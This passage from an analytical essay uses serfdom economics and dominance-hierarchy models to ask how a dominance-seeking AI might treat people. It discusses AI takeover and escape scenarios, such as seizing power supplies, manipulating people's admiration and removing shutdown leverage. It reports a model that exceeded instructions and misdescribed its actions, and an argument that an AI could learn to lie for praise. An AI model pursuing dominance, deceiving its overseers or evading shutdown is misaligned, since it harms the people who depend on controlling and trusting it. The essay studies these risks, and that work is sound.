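There is therefore better evidence that the loss of exit helped rulers take so much than that it was the reason states began. Even so, the evidence for the first claim is mostly models and selected cases such as Egypt and Peru.

### Needed but unable to leave

Rulers can also deliberately stop their subjects from leaving. The economist Evsey Domar proposed in 1970 that this explains much of the history of serfdom, under which peasants were bound to a lord's estate and owed him labour or payments. He argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together, although any two can.

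Suppose a peasant family can grow ten sacks of grain on free land. A landowner with similar land has to pay the family ten sacks to work for him, which leaves him nothing. Other landowners will bid for its labour too, because workers are scarce. If the law lets him bring back runaways, the family no longer has an outside option. He can then pay it the four sacks it needs to survive and keep six, even though the family is just as valuable to him as before.

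Domar's peasants, unlike Carneiro's, have land to move to. In a crowded valley, landowners don't need serfdom, because hungry people without land will work for little. Where land is plentiful, only the law can keep peasants from leaving. Unlike dominant animals competing for a scarce helper, landowners can avoid competing for peasants by agreeing to return one another's runaways, but they need a government to enforce the agreement.

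Domar took Russia as his main example. As the state expanded into the thinly populated steppe, peasants had more places to go, and the government steadily restricted their right to leave. By the end of the fifteenth century they could leave only around one date in late autumn. A century later the government was suspending even that right, and from 1649 landowners could reclaim runaways however long ago they had fled. Landowners with small estates pressed hardest for these laws, because richer ones were luring their peasants away.

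Domar recognised that western Europe did not fit his theory. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351, so workers became scarce and landowners had a strong reason to bind them to the land. In England, a law of 1351 ordered workers to accept the wages paid before the plague and restricted their movement. But employers broke the law to get workers, peasants fled to other estates and towns, and a large revolt in 1381 showed that enforcement was dangerous. By 1500, serfdom had almost disappeared from England. In Poland, Prussia and Bohemia, landowners instead imposed heavier labour duties over the following centuries.

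Historians disagree about why east and west diverged. Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that western peasants had stronger village communities, which helped them resist their lords together. Others emphasise that the west had more towns to flee to, or that eastern landowners could export grain at a profit, which made forced labour more lucrative. The comparison is imperfect because eastern serfdom tightened mostly a century or more after the plague, but it does show that a shortage of workers can have opposite results.

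*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, models how a landowner can use force to make a worker accept worse terms. The landowner pays the worker if the harvest succeeds and may punish him if it fails. Harder work makes success more likely. Before offering these terms, the landowner can spend money on force, such as guards who catch runaways, which makes refusing worse for the worker.

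Let P be the value of a successful harvest, a the chance of success, u what the worker would get elsewhere, and g the amount by which force reduces this. The worker accepts any terms worth at least u − g to him. If c(a) is what the effort costs him and c′(a) is the cost of a little more effort, a simple version of the model gives the landowner an expected profit of

a × [P − u + g − (1 − a)c′(a) − c(a)] − the cost of force

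Force lowers the wage, which the landowner pays only when the harvest succeeds. Harder work makes success more likely, so force saves him more when the worker works harder. The lower wage also makes hard work more profitable for him. He wants more force and more work when the harvest becomes more valuable, and less of both when the worker's alternatives improve.

In this version, P and u affect the landowner's use of force only through the difference between them. He uses more force if a labour shortage raises the value of a harvest (P) more than the worker's alternatives (u), and less if it raises the alternatives more. The first case resembles eastern Europe, with its grain exports and few towns, and the second resembles England. But a historian who has not measured both changes could fit the model to either outcome afterwards.

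In Bowles and Hammerstein's songbird example, being needed benefited the helper, because the older male could get more help only by sharing more of the brood. The model also reverses this effect, because the landowner can use force as well. When the worker's labour becomes more valuable and his alternatives stay the same, the worker ends up worse off. He receives u − g, so every increase in force directly reduces his welfare.

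The economic historians Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie studied records of more than 11,000 Bohemian villages from 1757, when serfdom was already well established. Landowners demanded more forced labour where there was more land per worker, as Domar would have expected. All these villages were under the same laws, so the result helps to explain how heavily landowners used serfdom once they had it, but not why Bohemia had serfdom and England did not.

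## What does the theory imply for people facing an AI that seeks dominance, and where does it fail to apply?

A lord whose serfs could neither run away nor defeat his guards could keep almost everything they grew. Some people who study AI risk fear that humanity could end up in the serfs' position. They usually imagine an AI taking power as a means to some other goal. Skew theory applies most directly to a different case, a hypothetical "dominance-driven agent" that values standing above others for its own sake. No example is known. The hypothesis is that programmers might give this drive to an AI that learned as the human brain does, or that the AI might acquire it by accident.

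### Where would the drive come from?

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the research organisation Astera, has spent years trying to explain human social drives so that programmers could build the good ones into AI. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes his picture of the brain as two interacting systems. One learns from experience, and the other, mostly hardwired, sets the goals and rewards that steer the learning. The second corresponds to an AI's reward function, the part of its code that scores what happens. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes focuses on two human rewards. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend or hero approves of us. Each has a hostile counterpart, which makes people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick a fight.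 Byrnes would leave both hostile versions and status-seeking out of AI.

Status-seeking may be hard to remove without also weakening the motive to follow norms. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, 2025) traces status-seeking to Approval Reward, which also leads people to follow norms when nobody is watching. An AI might learn to seek status first. If programmers rewarded it for one person's approval, Byrnes expects it would learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. It could end up with something like an ordinary status drive and be willing to lie and cheat for praise. Wanting praise differs from wanting people to submit, but both make an AI care about its position relative to people.

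In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that people who feared AI had confused intelligence with the wish to dominate. He wrote that evolution gave humans, chimpanzees, baboons and wolves a drive to dominate because they live in hierarchical groups, while orangutans, which are clever but not social, lack it. He expected engineers to build AI systems that were like a brilliant employee who doesn't want the boss's job.

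Coral gobies and paper wasps support the first half of his argument, since they have strict hierarchies and very small brains. Intelligence clearly doesn't produce the drive by itself. But whether engineers can reliably keep it out is a separate matter, and Byrnes admits that he has "no great plan for controlling AGI motivations at all". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is his term for an AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can.)

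Today's language models, which learn largely by imitating human writing, respond to rank. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, had two copies of the same small model rate film reviews, see each other's ratings and then revise their own. The copy labelled a junior trainee moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, while the copy labelled a senior expert did so in 24%. When Barkett gave the senior label to the weaker of two different models, the effect disappeared and both deferred about 75% of the time. These models had picked up the human habit of deferring to titles. The experiment gave them no chance to seek a higher rank, so it is not evidence of a drive for dominance.

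### Does kindness depend on equal power?

An AI with no wish to dominate might still treat people badly once their opinion of it no longer mattered. Byrnes wavered on this for a long time, and he presents it as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist, both of whom express his own views.

The pessimist thinks Approval Reward keeps people decent mainly because others might catch and shame them. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone finding out. If an AI were far more capable than any person, it could devise lies that nobody had a realistic chance of discovering, and then nothing would hold it back. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it. On this view, Approval Reward can make people of comparable power cooperate, but it cannot make a vastly more powerful AI kind.

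The optimist replies that people also take pride in their virtues. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they can't win that approval by manipulating anyone. Byrnes also notices that he worries about lying even to someone who wouldn't much mind, but hardly minds annoying people when he is confident he's right, so fear of discovery cannot be the main thing that keeps him honest. The optimist agrees that an AI restrained only by that fear would be very dangerous, because it would wait until it had a good enough plan.

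The pessimist argues that pride lasts only if people sometimes meet others who could catch them, because people start to think and act badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist disagrees, citing Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, the optimist thinks, stayed fairly sane and humble. If people do need such contact, programmers might find the cause of that need and change it in an AI, though the pessimist doubts they could.

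Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind survive extreme imbalances of power, but only in a certain kind of setup, and not automatically. The setup he favours starts with an innate dislike of being confused, which he thinks can grow into pride in being honest and clear. He is still unsure how this happens in people.

Lee's example only weakly supports the optimist, because Lee still faced elections and governed people who could emigrate. !Kung hunters fit the pessimist's account better, since they stay modest in a camp where everyone else mocks a boastful man and can walk away from him. Skew theory doesn't include the kind of motive the optimist describes, because it assumes that dominants concede only what they must.

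### Translating the model

To apply the concession model to people and an AI, we need a counterpart for each of its terms.

| Term | In an animal group | For people and a dominant AI |
|---|---|---|
| Group productivity (k) | Offspring the group raises | What people and the AI produce together |
| Dominant's solitary success (xd) | Offspring it would raise alone | What the AI would have without people |
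| Subordinate's solitary success (xs) | Offspring it would raise elsewhere | What people would have without the AI |
| Subordinate's share (p) | Its fraction of the offspring | The fraction of the output that people get |
| Chance of winning (f) | Chance of defeating the dominant | Chance that people could defeat the AI or shut it down |
| Relatedness (r) | Chance of sharing a gene | How much each side values the other's gains |

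Suppose people and an AI produce six units together, while the AI alone would produce four. The next table gives the smallest share that would keep people from leaving or fighting, if neither side values the other's gains. As in Reeve and Ratnieks's model of a fight to the death, the loser of a conflict gets nothing and the winner gets four units.

| What people would have alone | Their chance of winning | Smallest share |
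|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.27 |
| 0 | 40% | 0.27 |
| 0 | 10% | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, people cannot leave and have no chance of winning, so the minimum falls to zero. It would still be zero if the two sides together produced six hundred units.

That zero is the least that people could insist on. How much they would get depends on the AI's goals, and a simulation in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Four copies of a language model drew money from a shared pool for up to 12 rounds. After each round, whatever remained doubled, up to a limit. In one version, one copy was a "king" that moved last and could take everything the other three had left in the pool. The other three could not leave the game or stop the king.

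With GPT-4o, the king took about 30% of what remained in an average round, and the pool lasted all 12 rounds in every run. With GPT-4o-mini, the king took 96% and the pool collapsed almost at once. The four GPT-4o-mini agents earned only 42 units in total, compared with 953 for the GPT-4o agents, so the king also did badly by taking so much. That suggests poor foresight more than a desire for power. These are old models, Borah assigned the king its position, and each result comes from only five runs. Still, with the same unchecked power, the king treated the weaker agents very differently depending on the model.

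Relatedness is the hardest term to translate. Two sisters value each other's offspring equally, but people and an AI could value each other's gains by very different amounts, so r becomes two numbers. The more people value the AI's gains, the smaller the share they would accept, so an AI could gain by making people devoted to it. If people could produce one unit alone, and valued each unit the AI gained a quarter as much as one of their own, they would settle for 0.67 of a unit instead of one, like the half-sibling in the earlier example.

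In the concession model, even an AI that valued a unit of resources in people's hands half as much as one in its own would give them nothing extra, because it would still lose by handing a unit over. But the model treats every unit as equally valuable, which makes sense for offspring and may not for an AI that already has an enormous amount. If the AI instead valued resources by their logarithm, so that each doubling was worth the same to it, and gave people's holdings 1% of the weight of its own, it would do best to leave people about 1% of everything. A little goodwill could therefore leave people with a lot if the total were huge, whereas an AI with the hostile drives that Byrnes wants to leave out might see people's losses as gains.

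The tug-of-war model seems more favorable to the weak. People who were only a ten-thousandth as effective as the AI at competing would still get about 1% of the output, but they would have to put almost half of the joint resources into the contest, which they could not do if the AI controlled those resources. People would get close to nothing on the S-shaped curves that Nonacs and Hager prefer, where a small effort achieves almost nothing.

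### Who can refuse whom in 2026

The roles in the table are currently reversed. AI models run on computers that people own, and companies and governments can decide whether a model runs.

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then describe its actions inaccurately (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). In August, the company had slowed another release because it could not rule out that that model had "critical" abilities in hacking and other cyber operations. It also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

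Governments can refuse too. On 12 June, the Trump administration forced the AI company Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market. By the end of the month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also waiting for government approval. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took this as a sign that the policy covered the whole industry.

In the model's terms, people were the dominant party in all these cases and turned away or evicted a subordinate. The cases show that companies and governments will sometimes give up a valuable product because they consider it unsafe. But the cases are poor evidence about who would win a conflict, because the developers controlled the models throughout. The interruptions were also short. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

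Only a few companies and officials have this power. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the administration has not published its framework, so outsiders can't be sure which models it covers. Treating "people" as one party in the model therefore hides differences in their influence. Someone who objects to a particular AI may have no more influence over its release than a low-ranking goby has over who lives in its coral.

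### Where the comparison breaks down

Skew theory measures gains and losses only in offspring, so any reproduction a dominant leaves to an unrelated subordinate is a loss to itself. A dominance-driven agent might care more about submission than about resources, and could give up resources to get it. In *Three Notions of “Power”*, John Wentworth, who writes about AI, gives the example of Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424. Foreign envoys brought him gifts and made a show of submission, and he often sent them home with gifts worth more than theirs. People living under an AI with similar preferences might be comfortable but have no say in anything. In a model that measures only their share, they would appear well treated.

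Wentworth also doubts that very capable agents would use dominance much, because he sees it as a simple trick that evolved to help animals avoid damaging fights. He expects them to rely more on trade and on the ability to get things done. One commenter objected that the core of dominance is the credible threat, which works on clever opponents as well as stupid ones. Cant and Johnstone's work on animals supports the commenter, since it finds that a threat's force depends on whether the animal making it would benefit from carrying it out. But Wentworth thinks people want dominance roughly for its own sake, so an AI with human-like drives might want it whether or not it was useful.

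Skew theory also relies on natural selection. It assumes that dominants descend from animals that did not drive away useful helpers by taking too much, but the first dominant AI would have no such ancestors. It could ruin an arrangement that benefited it, as the GPT-4o-mini king did, and a more restrained rival would not necessarily replace it. Developers do choose which models to keep and build on, but they select for what satisfies customers and testers, which is closer to domestication. An AI that could foresee the results of its demands would not need selection to become restrained, but it would hold back only when that benefited it.

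People write the reward functions of the AI systems that might one day dominate them, whereas subordinate wasps do not design their queen. Byrnes considers the choice of reward function by far the most important opportunity to influence a brain-like AI. People could therefore avoid the problem by never building a dominance-driven agent, an option that skew theory does not include. But their control is incomplete. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* argues that a brain-like AI would have no Approval Reward unless programmers put it there, and that nobody yet knows how to do so. Language models already behave somewhat as if they had Approval Reward, because they imitate people who have it, but researchers disagree about whether this would last as the models became more powerful.

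People might also face several powerful AIs instead of one. Competition among the AIs could then raise people's share, as it does for a scarce helper. It would not if the AIs agreed not to bid against each other, as landowners did over runaway serfs. In the discussion of his essay, Wentworth expects highly capable agents to coordinate without a hierarchy, for example through markets. A commenter expects a single AI to hold a monopoly on violence and thinks others would keep only the resources it left them.

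The simple concession model treats the subordinate's outside option as fixed. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a landowner has to pay to worsen a worker's alternatives, but an AI might worsen people's alternatives just by being useful. If farms, hospitals and power grids came to depend on it, people who could once have produced one unit on their own might produce only a quarter of a unit, and their minimum share would fall from 0.17 to 0.04. This could happen without anyone intending it, just as the followers in Powers and Lehmann's simulation lost the option of living without a leader because their groups grew.

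A leader can also change what followers consider fair. *Can justice be fair when it is blind?* (2018), which simulates the evolution of despotism, found that hierarchy can bias followers' opinions of their leader's rules, even when people's preferences about how to divide resources could evolve. Skew models don't include this possibility, since subordinate animals in them always compare staying with leaving by the same measure.

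Finally, the theory assumes that an evicted subordinate has somewhere to go. Suppose that the AI would have four units alone but only 3.5 with people, because they used up more than they contributed. The concession model predicts that the two would separate, but people have nowhere else to live. The AI would have to support them at a loss, confine them to some part of the planet or kill them. People could therefore end up worse off than a subordinate with a share of zero, who in the model still belongs to the group.

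### How much weight can the prediction bear?

The core of the argument still holds despite these objections because bargaining does not depend on genes. Some of the animal models came from economics, and Domar's theory does not require peasants to be related to their landowners. *Avoiding the bullies* (2021) models cooperation among individuals who differ in their ability to win conflicts and can choose their partners. Their payoffs come from their dealings with one another, not from territories. In all these cases, a party that can neither leave nor resist cannot enforce a claim, whatever the two sides value.

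The concession model also makes the stronger claim that the dominant will take everything above the minimum. This claim has done badly in tests on animals, except in comparisons between whole populations or species. People living under one dominant AI would be a single group, which is the kind of case the theory predicts worst.

This poor record is only partly reassuring. Dominant insects may fail to adjust shares only because they know too little about their subordinates' alternatives. An AI that could estimate people's alternatives accurately might fit the concession model more closely than any insect does.

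The evidence also supports one of the two conditions for a minimum of zero more strongly than the other. Losing the option to leave doesn't by itself make a hierarchy despotic, as the island macaques and some settled foragers showed. The human cases suggest that the ability to resist matters more, and as of 2026 people still have it.

If they lost that too, they would depend on the AI's goodwill. Young animals, such as Siberian jays, often depend on their parents in this way and still do well, because parents favour their kin. An AI would not be related to anyone, so its designers would have to deliberately give it a similar concern for people, and Byrnes has so far only a tentative idea of how they could do that.

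## Would an AI that seeks dominance treat people better because it needs them?

An AI without goodwill might still have a selfish reason to keep people alive. As of 2026, people run the mines, chip factories and power stations that AI systems depend on, and they repair the data centres. An AI that killed those workers would eventually lose its hardware.

It is less clear how much this would help everyone else, or for how long. Being needed could keep people alive without giving them a good life. In the concession model, a subordinate gets only as much as it could get by leaving, however useful it is to the dominant. Landowners who badly needed peasants sometimes used more force on them.

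### Reasons for restraint

Stronger animals sometimes tolerate weaker ones because the weaker ones are useful to them. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys and rarely attack the young, apparently because the wolves catch rodents more easily there. People could exterminate honeybees but want them to pollinate crops. Rivals may also avoid each other because a desperate opponent can do a lot of damage. A powerful AI might tolerate or avoid people for similar reasons, even if it did not share their goals.

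These examples show that restraint is possible, but they are poor evidence of how likely it is. A count of existing relationships leaves out the worst ones, those with species that people have exterminated. Being useful does not guarantee good treatment either. People keep cattle because they need them, and they also decide how the cattle live and when they die.

Economists have a more exact argument, called comparative advantage, that a stronger party can gain by trading with a weaker one, even if the weaker party is worse at everything. Suppose an AI with a fixed number of chips can spend a day either writing programs or using robots to repair servers.

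| | Programs per day | Repairs per day | Programs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but it could write five programs in the time it takes to do one repair. If it gives a person two programs for each repair, it gains three. The person gets four programs a day instead of the one they could have written. If the AI then became ten times faster at programming but no faster at repairs, it could write 50 programs in the time one repair takes, so it would gain even more by hiring people.

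Any price between half a program and five programs per repair leaves both sides better off. Comparative advantage does not determine where in that range the price falls, just as pmin and pmax do not determine where between them a subordinate's share falls. An AI with all the bargaining power would pay barely more than half a program, so a person would earn hardly more than they could have produced without trading.

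An AI can copy itself, so it may not be short of time the way a busy lawyer is. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that its need for people depends on what else it is short of. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it should hire people to look after its servers, because people can live without chips. In return, it could give them things it can easily produce, such as vaccine formulas.

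If the AI is short of energy, people compete with it just by staying alive. It would use less energy by maintaining the servers itself, so its best course would be to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". An AI that built fusion reactors might no longer have this reason to get rid of people.

### Work that doesn't pay for food

Trade also requires that the AI cannot take what it wants. Suppose a plot of land grows just enough food for one person, whose work is worth 10 units a year to the AI. If the AI covered the plot with solar panels and computers, it would gain 30 units a year.

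A person who owns the plot and can keep the AI off it can go on eating. A person who has to rent the plot must outbid the AI, and cannot do so on a wage of 10. The renter may still have a comparative advantage at repairs, and the AI may want to hire them, but they cannot live on the pay. If the AI can take the land by force, even the owner may starve.

Better farming could solve the problem for a while. If the plot could feed five people, food for each person would cost 6 units, and a wage of 10 would cover it. If better computers then made the plot worth 100 units to the AI, food for each person would cost 20, and the wage would again be too low.

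The research group Epoch AI expects a similar race between progress and scarcity. According to its article *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, new technology might keep wages high for years, but progress must eventually slow, while land and energy will remain limited. The article's guess is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within a century. People could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity, according to the article. But under a dominant AI, this income would last only if the AI respected people's property or chose to support them.

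A more hopeful essay, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, argues that people are better placed than horses were when engines arrived. Engines could fully replace horses, whereas AI and people are not perfect substitutes. People can also use new technology to become more productive, and they will spend what their AIs earn on things that other people make. But the last point assumes that people own the AIs, so it does not apply to an AI that has escaped their control. The essay also accepts that comparative advantage guarantees people work, but not enough pay to buy food.

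The comparison with horses is worse for people because AI can be copied. A commenter on *What about the horses* estimates that it takes about 20 years to produce a new human worker and about 20 minutes to start a new AI worker. A person's advantage at a job would have to make up for that difference.

### Useful but not missed

People could also keep their wages and lose their leverage. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which AI can do any job if it has enough compute, or computing power. An employer will not pay a worker more than the compute needed to replace them would cost. If replacing someone takes CEU units of compute, and each unit adds A to the economy's output, the highest wage is

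A × CEU

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and replacing each would take one unit of compute. If the economy also has 100 units of compute, the workers produce half of its output. If it has 9,900 units, they produce 1%, although each worker earns the same in both cases.

Restrepo explains that the AI would not leave all repairs to people for good, even if they had a comparative advantage in them. If the number of servers grows a hundredfold and the number of people stays the same, people cannot do all the repairs, so the AI has to do most of them itself. People might still repair servers, or do work that growth doesn't depend on, such as live entertainment, but a strike would no longer stop anything essential. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in the world he describes "we would not be missed".

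In skew theory's terms, the AI's solitary success would have risen. Suppose it produces six units with people, as in the earlier example, but 5.9 without them instead of four. It gains only 0.1 units from keeping them. If people could produce nothing alone, the most it would be willing to leave them would fall from a third of the output to less than 2%.

Restrepo also finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI, because otherwise they could set up a zone without AI and live as they had before. This argument depends on an outside option, which a dominant AI could remove by taking over the zone. It can also fail in a free market if the zone has to compete with AI for scarce land or energy. Restrepo thinks this risk is limited, because AI would help expand the supply of these resources and people would own them. That is reasonable for an economy with secure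 property rights, but a dominant AI might not respect those rights.

### How long could the dependence last?

AI is improving quickly at skilled computer work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, it reported that this time was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which mostly involve software. The same month, forecasters at the AI Futures Project wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

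Progress in software may be a poor guide to progress elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. A robot that repairs a power line gets slower and more expensive feedback.

Physical work might therefore be where AI depends on people longest. Salib and Goldstein write that people are still far better than AI at most tasks involving handling complicated objects, such as folding laundry, but they do not expect this to last very long. The laundry robots they cite are from 2022 and 2024, so their evidence is already old. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) also think people might keep manual jobs for a time, but expect demand for their work to fall as robots improve.

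An AI would need people until machines could do every essential job in its supply chain, including building more machines. If the chain had 100 steps and machines could do 99 of them, the people who did the remaining step could still stop the whole chain. But there might be only a few thousand of those people. The AI could look after them and neglect the other eight billion, unless those workers refused to work on those terms.

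The AI could also shorten this period by designing better robots. Until the robots were ready, it would have reason to treat people well whatever it planned to do later, so good treatment during those years would be weak evidence of good treatment afterward.

### What happens when governments need people less?

People could lose leverage even if no AI wanted to dominate them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and economies serve people partly because they cannot run without them. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given rulers a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. If AI did all this work, people might still vote, but governments would have less to lose by ignoring them.

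Redistributing money may not restore the balance of power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that lives on its citizens' taxes depends on them, and that it would gain economic power over them if it lived on taxes from AI companies and supported its citizens instead. They also describe a worse outcome, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

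Drago and Laine compare this future with countries that live on oil or minerals, where governments can get rich without educating anyone and many neglect their people. But *The Intelligence Curse* cites political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea shows that neglect is not inevitable. Both countries had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to only 109.

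Neither ruler depended much on his people's work. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman and most of the Gulf monarchies built generous welfare states because their rulers faced credible threats of revolt. If so, these rulers shared their wealth because their subjects could resist, which fits the evidence from foragers. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless.

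Norway is a more encouraging case. It was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and it now has a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Institutions that people control can therefore keep serving them after the money stops coming from their work. This could matter while people still control AI, but it would not help much against an AI that had taken control of the institutions.

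*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technology advances without interruption and that people never challenge it. The criticism is fair, since voters, courts and companies can slow the replacement of people. But it mainly concerns whether people will lose their economic importance, and it gives no reason to think that a dominant AI would treat them well once they had lost it.

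### A need for subjects

An AI that wanted to rank above others would need subordinates. Better robots could replace people as workers, but might not replace them as subordinates if the AI specifically wanted people to submit to it. A drive for dominance could therefore give the AI a lasting reason to keep people alive.

An AI that seeks dominance might not need many people, though, and it might be just as satisfied with submissive copies of itself or simulated people. Or it might care only about outranking rivals. A chess champion gains little standing by beating beginners, and an AI that compared itself with other AIs could similarly lose interest in people altogether.

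Even if the AI did want human subjects, how well they lived would depend on what it counted as submission. Suppose the AI values forced obedience from one person at 1 unit and willing respect at 2. Keeping the person barely alive uses resources worth 0.1 units, and giving them a comfortable life uses resources worth 0.5.

| Treatment | Value to the AI | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced obedience, bare survival | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
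| Willing respect, comfortable life | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Respect through manipulation, bare survival | 2 | 0.15 | 1.85 |

If the AI valued only obedience, it would have no reason to keep people comfortable. If it wanted willing respect, it could not take that by force, so it would do better to treat people well. This resembles the songbird model of Bowles and Hammerstein, in which a dominant shares more because it cannot force a subordinate to work. But in the last row the AI uses 0.05 to manipulate people into admiring it, and they lose that leverage too. These numbers are invented, and with different ones, kindness could take fewer resources than any other way of winning respect.

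An AI that needs subjects could also leave people worse off than one that doesn't. An AI that had no use for people, and did not want their land or energy, might ignore them, but one that wanted subjects would have a reason to stop them from leaving. If it enjoyed its rank most when people visibly suffered from their low rank, it would even have a reason to make their lives worse, and keeping them alive would prolong the harm.

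### Would legal rights change the bargain?

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. They want to prevent a conflict that both sides would regret. Without such rights, they argue, people and a capable AI with different goals face choices like these:

| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
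| People do not attack | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Here an attack means trying to destroy the other side or permanently take away its power. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they could have had. A treaty would not solve the problem, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

Courts can enforce small contracts, however, such as an agreement to exchange a vaccine for some compute. If each trade is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 units to each, slightly more than a successful attack. Both sides then have a reason to keep the peace if each expects the other to do so.

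This calculation assumes that future gains are worth as much as present ones. Salib and Goldstein write that if future gains were worth less, peace would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the value of each trade declines very slowly. If each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 300 units. The total exceeds 5,000 only if the decline is less than 0.06% per trade. The decline could be that small with thousands of trades a day, so the objection weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

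A more serious problem is that an attack ends all trade in this model, whereas landowners who had subdued their peasants kept profiting from their work for centuries. An AI that could defeat people might also keep them working, on its own terms. If it valued dominance for its own sake, it would have a further reason to prefer this, because it would dislike facing people as equals in court.

The cost of fighting still gives people some protection. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer a peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%. If the AI instead had a 95% chance of winning, it could expect 76% and people 4%. A settlement could then leave people with anything from 4% to 24%. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI that could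 win at almost no cost, and gained nothing from trade, would have no reason to cooperate.

Rights for AIs may therefore be most useful while people are still stronger. People, as the dominant side, would be offering something like a peace incentive, which makes rebellion less attractive to AI. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) also suggests that a stable legal status could encourage advanced AI to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy or improve themselves, to keep the balance of power from shifting too quickly.

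*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving an AI inalienable ownership of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and of the computers it needs to exist. This would remove one of the AI's main reasons to fear people. It would also take away much of people's power to switch the AI off, which now gives them a strong bargaining position.

*Against Coercion* argues that AIs would stay loyal to such an arrangement partly because it would protect them from one another. If several AIs were about equally strong, each might want courts that could stop the others from seizing its computers. People's property might be safer under those courts than under a single dominant AI. But the AIs could also protect only one another's rights, as forager men stopped one another from ruling the band while keeping authority over their wives.
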